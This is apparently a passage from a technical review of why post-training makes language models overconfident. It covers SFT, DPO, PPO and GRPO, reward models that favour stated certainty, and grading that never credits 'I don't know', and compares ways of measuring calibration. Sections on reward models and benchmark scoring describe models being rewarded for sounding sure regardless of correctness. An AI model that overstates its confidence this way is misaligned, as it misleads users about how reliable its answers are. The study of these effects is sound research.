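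Text prediction uses the same loss, but if B follows in 75 of 100 equivalent passages, the loss is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 0.75. An SFT dataset usually pairs each prompt with one response, and training repeats that pair several times. The target probability for that response is always 1, even if other responses would have been just as good.

This mechanism can both sharpen the probabilities and reorder the options. While the model still gets some training questions wrong, lowering the loss means reordering their options. Once it gets them all right, multiplying every logit by a number above 1 lowers the loss further. In the toy experiment, training on choices raised accuracy from 70 to 100 per cent, so the training must have reordered the options on many questions. After that, only wider logit gaps could reduce the loss.

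Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested how the data and length of training affect calibration. They fine-tuned Llama 7B for three passes on either Alpaca or OpenAssistant, sampled to the same size. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca's 52,000 examples from 175 human-written seed tasks, and volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant conversations. The researchers measured calibration on MMLU, on predicting the next token of ordinary text, and on producing the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage.

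Fine-tuning generally worsened calibration on all three tests, so the problem extends beyond option letters. Alpaca worsened it most. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than the base model after one pass but quickly got worse in later ones. The early gain may come from learning to follow the instructions. The later decline is what we would expect from the loss when training repeats the same targets. By contrast, longer training on large and varied text generally improved calibration in Pythia, a family of small base models.

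Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how varied their responses are. They mapped the responses by meaning and found that Alpaca's fell into dense clusters, while OpenAssistant's were spread more evenly. They call this explanation a presumption, and the datasets differ in other ways too, since a model wrote Alpaca's responses and people wrote OpenAssistant's.

The training method had a clearer effect. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, calibration error often rose by only about 0.001 as training continued, while full fine-tuning made it visibly worse. But LoRA doesn't guarantee good calibration. Four of the six toy schemes that He and colleagues tested caused overconfidence, even though all six used LoRA.

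### Rewards for sounding sure

Preference training can create the same one-sided pressure as SFT. DPO treats each pair of responses as a two-option question with one right answer. If the data contain only one judgement of a pair, widening the gap between the two responses always lowers the loss. This may be why DPO-Choice produced the most overconfidence in the toy experiment, and why Mistral's confidence rose at the DPO stage.

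The reward can also favour qualities other than correctness. For the ideal reward-trained policy, the log odds of two answers shift by the difference in their rewards, so answers with a quality that earns reward become more probable, even if that quality doesn't make them more likely to be right. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2024) shows that stated confidence is one such quality.

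In the first test, models answered questions from CommonsenseQA and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Two models that had been through only SFT used a wide range of scores. Their preference-trained versions, one trained with PPO and one with DPO, gave mostly high scores.

To find the cause, the researchers took pairs of better and worse responses from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. They added a random confidence score to the end of each response, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). They tested the reward model ArmoRM and a DPO-trained model, which can serve as a reward model because its probabilities imply a reward for each response.

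Without the added confidence score, both models usually preferred the better response. When two copies of the same response differed only in the score, both models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even if the response was the worse of its original pair. When the better response had a low score and the worse one a high score, the models chose the worse response much more often than they did without the scores. The scores were random, so they held no information about quality.

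Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better response of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the response with its confidence score removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of past rewards, $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. If a response scores 0.5 above the average, stating a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.4 to its reward and stating 0.1 subtracts 0.4. For a response 0.5 below the average, the signs reverse.

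On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PPO-M with Llama 3 8B lowered ECE by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary PPO. Both remedies had lower ECE and higher AUROC than ordinary PPO across the six datasets and two model families tested. Neither needs correct answers for training. However, both tie confidence to the reward model's score, so a fluent wrong answer that scores highly would still get a higher reward if it expressed certainty.

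Ordinary PPO raised ECE and lowered AUROC compared with SFT alone. A simple change of scale can hardly explain the lower AUROC.

All of this evidence, however, concerns verbalized confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated verbalized confidence, or the reverse. The experiments show that reward models can favour certainty for its own sake, but not that this preference inflates the probability of an option letter.

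Studies also disagree on whether RLHF adds to the harm from SFT. Zhu and colleagues found no significant rise in ECE when they applied PPO to their Alpaca-trained model, while He and colleagues saw confidence keep rising in AlpacaFarm's PPO stage. Both studies started from Llama 7B. The results could differ because Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for PPO, which had limited the damage from SFT in their other experiments, or because their model was already poorly calibrated before PPO.

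### Rewarding a whole response for being right

RLVR has no reward model that could score confident wording higher, but Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that it still produces overconfidence.

Suppose a right response has a logit $g$ above a wrong one and these are the only two. The expected reward equals the probability of the right response:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dg} = p(1-p)$$

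The slope is positive for every finite $g$, so without a penalty, widening the margin always increases the reward. Ma and colleagues argue that similar questions produce similar logits, so these extreme margins carry over from the training questions to similar ones. The right answer doesn't carry over as reliably, because changing one number in a mathematics problem can change its solution. The model then gives a wrong answer with a probability close to 1.

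Their formal proposition is stronger than what they prove. It states that an optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. They acknowledge in the appendix that any mix of correct responses earns the same reward, so the objective allows a model to keep a variety of correct solutions. For a question answered with one letter, this difference doesn't matter because only one response is correct.

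The commonest training algorithm also has a brake. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to each question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

A positive advantage $A_i$ makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If seven of eight responses are right, each right one gets an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. When a model has a 99 per cent chance of success on a question and its attempts are independent, this happens in about 92 per cent of groups of eight. The objective sets no limit on margins, but in practice they grow very slowly once the model nearly always succeeds.

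Ma and colleagues also claim that improving an overconfident model's accuracy conflicts with improving its calibration. If the model is more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones, making right responses more likely raises its average confidence, but better calibration requires lowering it. Their proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, although training raises it.

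The conflict can disappear if accuracy changes. Suppose right responses have a confidence of 0.95, wrong ones 0.85, and half of all responses are right. Average confidence is then 0.90, which is 0.40 above accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 0.60, average confidence rises only to 0.91, and the gap shrinks to 0.31. This fits the paper's finding that overall ECE fell after ordinary RLVR on Qwen3-8B.

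The practical evidence for a trade-off is mixed. When both methods had to state a confidence, one that adds a Brier score to the reward reached 32.8 per cent accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 40.0 per cent for ordinary GRPO. Over five mathematics tests, the two methods averaged much closer scores, at 56.5 and 57.4 per cent respectively.

Their remedy is Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), in which the model writes its solution, then a marker, then a confidence score between 0 and 1. DCPO trains the solution tokens only on whether the answer is right, and the confidence tokens only on how close the score is to a target. The target is halfway between the share of right answers in the group of attempts and the result of this attempt.

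Over the same five tests, DCPO reached 60.8 per cent accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, while ordinary GRPO had an ECE of 0.372 for its written confidence. When Ma and colleagues trained both parts of the response on a joint signal instead of separate ones, accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent and ECE rose to 0.258.

DCPO's target still favours some exaggeration. DCPO penalises the absolute distance from the target, so the best confidence to state is the median target. If 70 per cent of attempts are right and the model can't tell which, the targets are 0.85 for right attempts and 0.35 for wrong ones, and the model does best by stating 0.85, which is above its actual accuracy. More importantly for token probabilities, the solution still receives the ordinary reward for correctness. DCPO therefore improves the model's stated confidence but doesn't remove the pressure on the probabilities of the solution's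 tokens.

### How clipped updates raise probabilities

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, look for the cause in GRPO's update rule. GRPO computes the ratio $\rho$ of each token's current probability to its probability when the response was sampled. Typically, a rule called clipping stops the reward from pushing the token's probability up once $\rho$ exceeds $1 + \epsilon$, or down once $\rho$ falls below $1 - \epsilon$. Clipping keeps any one update from going too far.

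The strength of the push is proportional to $\rho$ times the advantage, so upward and downward pushes behave differently even though the limits look symmetrical. As a token's probability rises, $\rho$ grows and the upward push gets stronger until $\rho$ reaches its limit, whereas the downward push gets weaker as a probability falls and $\rho$ shrinks. Any penalty for moving away from a reference model then pulls back up probabilities that have fallen too low.

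The limits also reset with each new batch of responses. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a token that starts at 0.50 and reaches the limit every time rises to 0.60, 0.72 and 0.86 over three batches, and could approach 1 in the fourth. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so training on a correct solution raises the probability of its incidental wording along with the steps that made it correct.

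This account probably explains only part of the rise. The penalty also pulls down probabilities that have climbed above the reference, and many recent training runs leave it out. Ma and colleagues set it to zero. They also let probabilities rise by 28 per cent but fall by only 20 per cent before clipping, which would add to an upward drift.

Zhou and colleagues tracked the effect in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B during GRPO training on mathematics problems. At the start, average token confidence was 0.78 on the easiest problems and 0.69 on the hardest. After 240 steps it was 0.86 on both, and the spread among responses had fallen by more than half. They describe confidence as concentrating near 100 per cent, which overstates these averages.

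The lost gap in confidence between easy and hard problems is stronger evidence for this view than the overall rise in confidence, because multiplying all log odds by one factor would tend to leave confidence lower on the hard problems. The model did get better at hard problems during training, which would justify some of the convergence, but its confidence also rose on wrong solutions. These results come from one small model.

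### Grading that never credits "I don't know"

Benchmark scoring, as well as the training algorithm, may encourage models to answer confidently. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, so developers who train for high scores end up rewarding confident guesses.

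In He and colleagues' terms, this first affects the format factor, because "I don't know" is a form of reply, and it loses probability to replies that contain an answer. It need not change how the answers compare with each other. A benchmark that takes the most probable letter as the model's choice gives the same score whether that letter has a probability of 0.40 or 0.99.

When grading scores a randomly sampled answer, a model scores higher on average if it puts more probability on the option most likely to be correct. Suppose a calibrated model gives four options probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Sampling from these probabilities gives an expected accuracy of 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.30, while always choosing the top option gives 0.40. RLVR scores sampled responses, so the same incentive applies during training.

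Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing confident wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance. If a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above 0.75. This would discourage wild guessing, but it would not by itself restore calibrated probabilities. Above the threshold, a model still gets the highest expected score by always giving its top answer, whether that answer's chance of being right is 0.80 or 0.99.

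## The view that an option letter's probability is the wrong thing to read

On this view, much of the overconfidence comes from reading an aligned model's first token instead of the answer it then gives. The other two views both treat an option letter's probability as the model's confidence in that option, as researchers still commonly do. For example, *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) instructs three small models to output only a letter, applies the softmax to the logits of A to D, and describes the result as model confidence.

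### How a first token can mislead

Aligned models often open with "Sure" or an explanation. Suppose that on one kind of question, a model opens with a bare letter in 20 per cent of its replies, and 95 per cent of those letters are B. In the other 80 per cent, it explains first and then answers B 70 per cent of the time. Its overall probability of answering B is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.75. If B is right in 75 per cent of such cases, the model is well calibrated. But a researcher who reads the letter probabilities at the first token gets 0.95 for B after rescaling them to sum to 1, or 0.19 without rescaling.

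The example assumes that the model's immediate answers are more one-sided than the answers it reaches after an explanation. If both kinds of reply favoured B equally, the rescaled letter probability would be correct no matter how rarely the model opened with a letter.

A letter at the start of a reply may not be an answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which the first-token reading scores as A.

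Post-training can also leave the opening token with little effect on whether the answer is right. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on school mathematics problems. The aligned version gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995. When the researchers forced it to start with less likely tokens from its top 20, its answers were right almost as often. The base model spread probability more widely across opening tokens, and its accuracy fell as the openings became less likely. These openings were not option letters, so the result shows only that a first-token probability of 0.995 need not reflect confidence in an answer.

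### First tokens and written answers in 2024

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the most probable option letter at the first position of a model's reply differs from the option the full reply chooses. They used a classifier to identify the option chosen in the reply. They tested six aligned models on MMLU and on 414 survey questions about public issues, presenting each question ten times with the options in different orders.

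The survey questions produced the largest mismatches. Among the Llama 2 chat models, the two readings disagreed in 66.2 per cent of cases at 7 billion parameters and 13.3 per cent at 70 billion. Refusals were one important cause, though many mismatches occurred without a refusal. The smallest model refused about half of the survey questions, but a researcher could still rank the option letters by probability.

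MMLU is closer to the tests that researchers use for calibration. Here the prompt told the models to give only a single letter:

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy of written answer | Accuracy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
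| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

The study did not measure calibration, but its accuracy figures suggest how much it could matter whether one reads the option letter or the written answer. Scoring the written answer while keeping the letter's probability as the confidence lowers Llama 2 7B's overconfidence by 6.1 percentage points. It lowers the 70B model's by only 1.7 points, which is too little to explain a large calibration error.

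On the survey questions, changing the instruction from "select one option" to the stricter "start your answer with a single letter" reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but did not eliminate it. Adding a sample answer that ended in "Answer: C" made the problem worse. The first-token reading of Llama 2 70B was then C about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32.1 per cent under the strictest instruction, while its written answers were spread more evenly over the options.

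A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more stable than first-token choices when the researchers altered the prompt. For Mistral, the only model whose first-token choices matched its written answers, the two were about equally stable.

Reading the text also introduces errors, because a program must decide which answer the text contains. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored the same Qwen3-8B replies with three extraction rules and got accuracies from 54.59 to 90.37 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that simple string matching identified the chosen option in only 55 per cent of their survey replies, while a classifier they trained reached 99 per cent.

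### The same check on newer models

Later studies show that the mismatch depends heavily on what comes just before the scored token. Cappelletti and colleagues looked at the most probable token in the whole vocabulary and counted how often it was an option letter. They then placed a phrase such as "my answer is:" at the start of the model's reply, an addition known as an answer stem, and counted again. They also measured calibration with adaptive calibration error (ACE), a variant of ECE meant to avoid the problems of fixed bins. These are the MMLU results:

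| Aligned model | Letter ranked first, no stem | Letter ranked first, with stem | ACE, no stem | ACE, with stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 0.206 | 0.129 |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 0.246 | 0.213 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 0.187 | 0.167 |

Adding the stem cut calibration error by 37 per cent for Llama and by 5 to 13 per cent for the other three models. Some of that improvement may come from accuracy, which rose from 63.1 to 68.4 per cent for Llama. Qwen2 counts against this view because it already opened with a letter on most questions, yet it had the highest calibration error of the four both with and without the stem.

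*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme failure. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with a letter. It then asked how many of 100 readers who had seen only a short note would get the question right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. Three Qwen3 models nearly always began by answering the quoted question. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the five permitted numbers together had a median probability of about 3 in 10<sup>15</sup>. Rescaling their probabilities still produced normal-looking forecasts, but the AUROC averaged 0.49 across the three models, no better than chance.

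Reading the right position, with an answer stem that began "Out of 100 such readers", recovered some discrimination and raised the AUROC to 0.62. The average Brier score improved from 0.475 to 0.254, but the probabilities were still poor, since always forecasting 0.5 would have scored 0.25.

A token can be informative even when its probability is low. Guo, Zhang and colleagues also tested P(True), a method in which the model judges a proposed answer and the researcher reads the probability of the word "True". The software library lm-polygraph read that probability at a position where Qwen3 models were about to write a letter instead, which gave an AUROC of 0.473 on trivia questions. Comparing "True" with "False" at the same position raised the AUROC to 0.860, although both words had almost no probability there. Using an answer stem gave only a slightly higher AUROC of 0.868.

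The mismatch almost disappears under a suitable prompt. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) told 13 base and aligned models to answer with a single letter and supplied "Answer:" at the start of the reply. The letter each model wrote matched its most probable letter in at least 98.5 per cent of cases, except for two base models that sometimes wrote no letter. Agreement is almost automatic here, because the model continues from the position where the researchers read the logits and always takes the most probable token. The models could still have broken the agreement by opening with other words or arguing against their own letter, but they rarely did either.

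### One answer, several wordings

When a question has no lettered options, the probability of an answer is split among its wordings. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and it gives only five replies. The first column of numbers might describe a base model, and the second the same model after training on full-sentence replies:

| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.02 |
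| It is Paris | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| The capital is Paris | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Lyon | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| The capital is Lyon | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| **All replies that mean Paris** | **0.80** | **0.80** |

The model's confidence in Paris is 0.80 in both columns. The probability of the most likely reply rises from 0.30 before training to 0.70 after, so anyone who judges confidence by that probability would conclude that the model has become much surer. The entropy over replies falls from 2.14 to 1.29 bits, while the entropy over the two cities stays at 0.72 bits.

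The first token is even less informative. The probability of opening with "The" rises from 0.27 to 0.89, and either city could follow that opening. In the second column, the informative token comes after "The capital is", where Paris has a probability of 0.70/0.89, or about 0.79.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in the title of their paper, *Surface Form Competition*. "Computer" and "PC" can express the same answer, so each takes probability from the other. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition as

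$$\mathrm{SFC} = \sum_{\ell} \bigl(P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x)\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ is a listed answer to question $x$ and $G_\ell$ is the set of all its wordings, including $\ell$ itself. If the listed answers are the bare words "Paris" and "Lyon", the first column gives (0.80 − 0.30) + (0.20 − 0.15) = 0.55.

Competition can't change the chosen answer if the total probability of the unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two listed answers. Here the gap is only 0.15. If "Paris" had 0.10 and "It is Paris" had 0.48, "Lyon" would be chosen with 0.15, even though the strings that mean Paris would still total 0.80.

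When different wordings of an answer compete for probability, the probability of any one wording understates the model's confidence in that answer, so this competition cannot by itself make a letter overconfident. It can exaggerate the effect of post-training, because a model trained to favor one wording gives that string more probability without becoming surer of the answer. With lettered options, a change in the model's uncertainty about the answer format similarly affects letter probabilities that have not been rescaled.

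### Calibration over meanings

The remedy is to add up the wordings before measuring calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, defines a function $B$ that assigns every reply $z$ to question $x$ to a class, such as "Paris". The probability of class $k$ is

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

When replies are grouped into classes by meaning, the most probable class is the model's answer, and its probability is the model's confidence. The model is calibrated over meanings if this confidence matches how often the answer is right. Nobody can list every possible reply, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimate the confidence by sampling 50 replies at a temperature of 1 and taking the share in the largest class. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that semantic entropy, a related measure, is insensitive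 to paraphrase because it also groups sampled replies by meaning.

Training on text prediction never mentions meanings, so it is not obvious that it should calibrate them. The argument starts from a model that is 70 per cent confident on a group of questions but right on only 60 per cent of them. Suppose it lowered the probability of every wording of its top answer by the same factor until they summed to 0.60, and raised all other replies to match. The relative probabilities of the wordings within each group would stay the same, so the average loss would change only through the two totals:

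$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696 \quad\longrightarrow\quad -0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.673$$

The adjustment lowers the loss, so a well-trained base model should already include it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

The harder question is whether a model could learn such an adjustment. It writes one token at a time, so making Paris less likely overall means changing the probabilities of "Paris", "It" and "The" at the very first position. To do that, the model must be able to predict which answers are likely to follow each opening. By the paper's argument, a base model should therefore be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, even if it cannot identify the correct answer. This part of the argument rests on an informal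 assumption and on proofs of weaker claims.

The researchers tested it by training small LoRA add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each add-on had to output the model's distribution of final answers directly from the question. On school mathematics problems, the models and reply styles for which this was easy also had low calibration error. Most of the difficult cases involved chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

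The main experiments consist of more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated, whether they answered in a word or phrase or in a full sentence. This view would predict that calibration holds across such changes in wording.

Chain-of-thought worsened the calibration of base models on mathematics by unexpectedly making them underconfident. This happens because confidence is defined as the share of sampled solutions that reach the most common answer. If 60 per cent of the solutions to every problem reach the right answer and the rest scatter over different wrong ones, the most common answer is right almost every time, but its confidence is only 0.60. Aligned models with chain-of-thought were also underconfident on the easier mathematics set, GSM8K, but overconfident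 on the harder one.

### Aligned models are still overconfident

The most serious evidence against this view comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who grouped replies by meaning. Many of the aligned models they tested were still miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence, even when the replies were short answers or single sentences. If reading single tokens caused most of the overconfidence, grouping replies by meaning should have removed it.

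In a comparison within one model family, the base model, Mistral 7B, and the SFT version of Zephyr were better calibrated over meanings than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. He et al. had found the same pattern in option letters. Since the miscalibration appears at the same training stage under two very different ways of reading the model, neither result is likely to be just a product of the method used.

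Grouping errors are also unlikely to explain the overconfidence. In the full-sentence tests, another language model extracted the answers and grouped the replies by meaning. Merging different answers by mistake would inflate confidence. But base models were well calibrated under the same procedure, so the errors would have to occur mainly with aligned models.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the format explanation on six pairs of base and aligned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They supplied "Answer:" before reading the letter's probability, and ran the aligned models with and without the chat template, the markup that separates a user's messages from the model's replies. On MMLU, average ECE rose from 0.062 for the base models to 0.193 for the aligned models without the template, and to 0.220 with it. The template therefore accounted for about a sixth of the total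 increase.

Both this study and the one by Yao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with "Answer:" supplied inside the chat template. The letter the model wrote was almost always its most probable letter, yet its ECE was 0.167, compared with 0.066 for its base model. The prompts were not identical, but a mismatch between the most probable letter and the written answer can hardly explain this model's overconfidence.

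A defender of the view could reply that supplying "Answer:" forces an immediate answer from a model that would normally explain first, and that its confidence might be better calibrated after an explanation. The chain-of-thought results offer little support for this. Aligned models were miscalibrated there too, and whether they were overconfident or underconfident depended on the difficulty of the problems.

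The view still explains part of the error. Reading the wrong token can make a model look more overconfident than it is. Nakkiran and colleagues did not read letter probabilities on the same questions, so their results don't show how much calibration improves when one reads the probabilities of meanings instead.

### Telling this view apart from the others

The most direct test would be to ask a base model and its aligned version the same questions, with and without lettered options, and measure confidence both by letter and by meaning. If the letter is the problem, the calibration gap between the two models should shrink sharply when confidence is measured by meaning. If alignment only sharpens the probabilities, the gap should remain, and adjusting a single temperature should close most of it.

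The view also predicts that calibration error will rise with the mismatch between the first letter and the written answer, so models and prompts with almost no mismatch should show little overconfidence. Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are evidence against the strong form of this prediction. A weaker form, in which mismatch adds to error from some other cause, is consistent with the improvement from answer stems.

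Shuffling the options should change first-token choices more than written answers, because a habit of starting with a particular letter would have less influence on a reply that discusses the options first. When a prompt stops just before a one-word answer, as with the colour of the marble, the format leaves little room to misread the model's probabilities, so a large error there needs another explanation.

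## Whether post-training always worsens calibration, and which step does it

In most published comparisons, an aligned model is less well calibrated to correctness than its base model. Some of the exceptions depend only on how the researchers measured calibration. If the worse calibration also depended only on the measurement method, the three views would have little to explain.

### Two measures and three ways of reading confidence

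In 2024, Oh and Hwang tested whether post-training still worsens calibration when the method changes. They compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen models, without giving them worked examples. The questions came from MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC-Easy (school science), MedMCQA (medicine) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks).

The researchers extracted confidence in three ways. The first sums the scores of all the tokens in an option's text. The second takes only the lowest token score, because options such as "2.2x10<sup>11</sup> kg" and "2.2x10<sup>14</sup> kg" share most of their text and they wanted to emphasise the part that differs. The third uses the score of the option letter.

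ECE fell while static calibration error (SCE) rose or hardly changed for OLMo-7B and Qwen-72B on HellaSwag and for Llama 3 8B on the humanities part of MMLU, among other cases. When Oh and Hwang switched to the lowest-scoring token, SCE fell by 1 to 6 per cent for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on HellaSwag and PIQA, but with option letters it rose for every model on every task.

ECE and SCE can move in opposite directions because ECE usually looks only at the chosen option, while SCE covers them all. Suppose a model's favourite option is right 70 per cent of the time, both before and after training, and each of the others is right 10 per cent of the time:

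| | Favourite | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which it is right | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability before training | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Probability after training | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

ECE on the chosen option falls from 0.15 to zero. If the options appear in random order, SCE rises from 0.075 to 0.09, because the model now assigns too much probability to its second choice and too little to the last two. ECE can also fall because the base model was badly underconfident without worked examples, as He and colleagues found.

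Oh and Hwang conclude that post-training consistently harms calibration under the stricter conditions of SCE with option letters. They justify this combination by saying that it covers every option and that the letters share no text. But they singled it out after other combinations had given mixed results, which makes the consistency less impressive.

They also ranked the models by the relative rise in SCE. The ranking was much the same on every task, with OLMo-7B always first and Qwen2-72B always last. They attribute this mainly to differences in training data and algorithms. The base models may also explain part of the ranking, since a small absolute rise is a large relative rise when the initial error is small.

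### Larger gaps in newer models

Later results leave less doubt. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tested base and aligned models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They supplied five worked examples, so the base models had seen the answer format.

| Model | Base ECE | Aligned ECE | Base accuracy | Aligned accuracy |
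|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.07 | 0.66 | 11.2% | 14.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.02 | 0.64 | 27.9% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.02 | 0.53 | 42.4% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.04 | 0.48 | 49.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.06 | 0.33 | 28.7% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.04 | 0.47 | 32.1% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.45 | 43.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.19 | 32.7% | 37.7% |

These ECE values must be calculated from the chosen option alone. If ECE pooled all ten options, a model with the aligned Gemma 3 12B's accuracy could reach only about 0.12, even if it put all its probability on one letter. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives about 93 per cent for the aligned model. The base model's average confidence was within a few points of its 42 per cent accuracy. Hu and colleagues found a similar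 jump on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the Gemma 3 family's average confidence rose from around 40 per cent to over 90.

The same calculation gives an average confidence of only about 0.57 for the aligned Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training therefore worsened calibration in all eight models, but how much seems to depend heavily on the developer's training recipe.

SFT also worsened calibration in languages that its training data hardly covered. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied SFT alone to three base models and tested the results on two multilingual versions of MMLU, GlobalMMLU (42 languages) and MMLU-ProX (29 languages). After training on the Tulu 3 data, ECE on GlobalMMLU rose from 0.051 to 0.185 for Gemma 2 2B, from 0.041 to 0.066 for Mistral 7B and from 0.023 to 0.073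 for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy rose by less than four percentage points in each case. In Yoruba, which the training data did not contain, confidence rose and accuracy stayed the same.

Mistral 7B on MMLU-ProX is an exception. The same training lowered its ECE from 0.150 to 0.129 and raised its accuracy from 23.8 to 31.2 per cent. A model that starts out poorly calibrated can end up better calibrated if training improves its answers enough.

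The study also tested label smoothing, which takes part of SFT's usual target probability of 1, here a tenth, and spreads it evenly over all tokens. Widening the gaps between logits then eventually stops lowering the loss. After training on another dataset, OpenHermes, Gemma's ECE on GlobalMMLU was 0.317 without smoothing and 0.044 with it, at almost the same accuracy. This suggests that the target of 1 causes much of the overconfidence from SFT, although smoothing could also be offsetting overconfidence from another source.

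Aligned models are also overconfident when they write out short factual answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of base and aligned models on 22,267 trivia questions. The aligned model had a higher ECE in every pair. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262. When confidence was at least 0.95, the base models were right 96 to 97 per cent of the time and the aligned models only 74 to 89 per cent.

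They define confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer, so it depends on how the answer is worded. If a model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.30 and writes only that word, its confidence is 0.30. If it writes "The capital is Lyon", giving each of the first three words 0.98 and "Lyon" still 0.30, its confidence is 0.73. A model that has learned to answer in sentences would therefore score higher on this measure even if the probability it gives the city stayed the same.

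### Weights or chat template

When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran aligned models with and without the chat template, most of the rise in average ECE on MMLU came from tuning, which added 13.1 percentage points, against 2.7 for the template. The individual models differ widely:

| Model | ECE added by tuning (points) | ECE added by template (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.2 | 2.9 |
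| Qwen3 4B | 19.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.2 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.0 | 2.3 |

In the two Llama models, the template harmed calibration about as much as the tuning did, but in Qwen3 4B it did almost no harm. Within each family, tuning harmed the smaller model's calibration more. These figures should not be compared with those from other studies, because the paper's highest ECE values are inconsistent with its description of which options the ECE covers.

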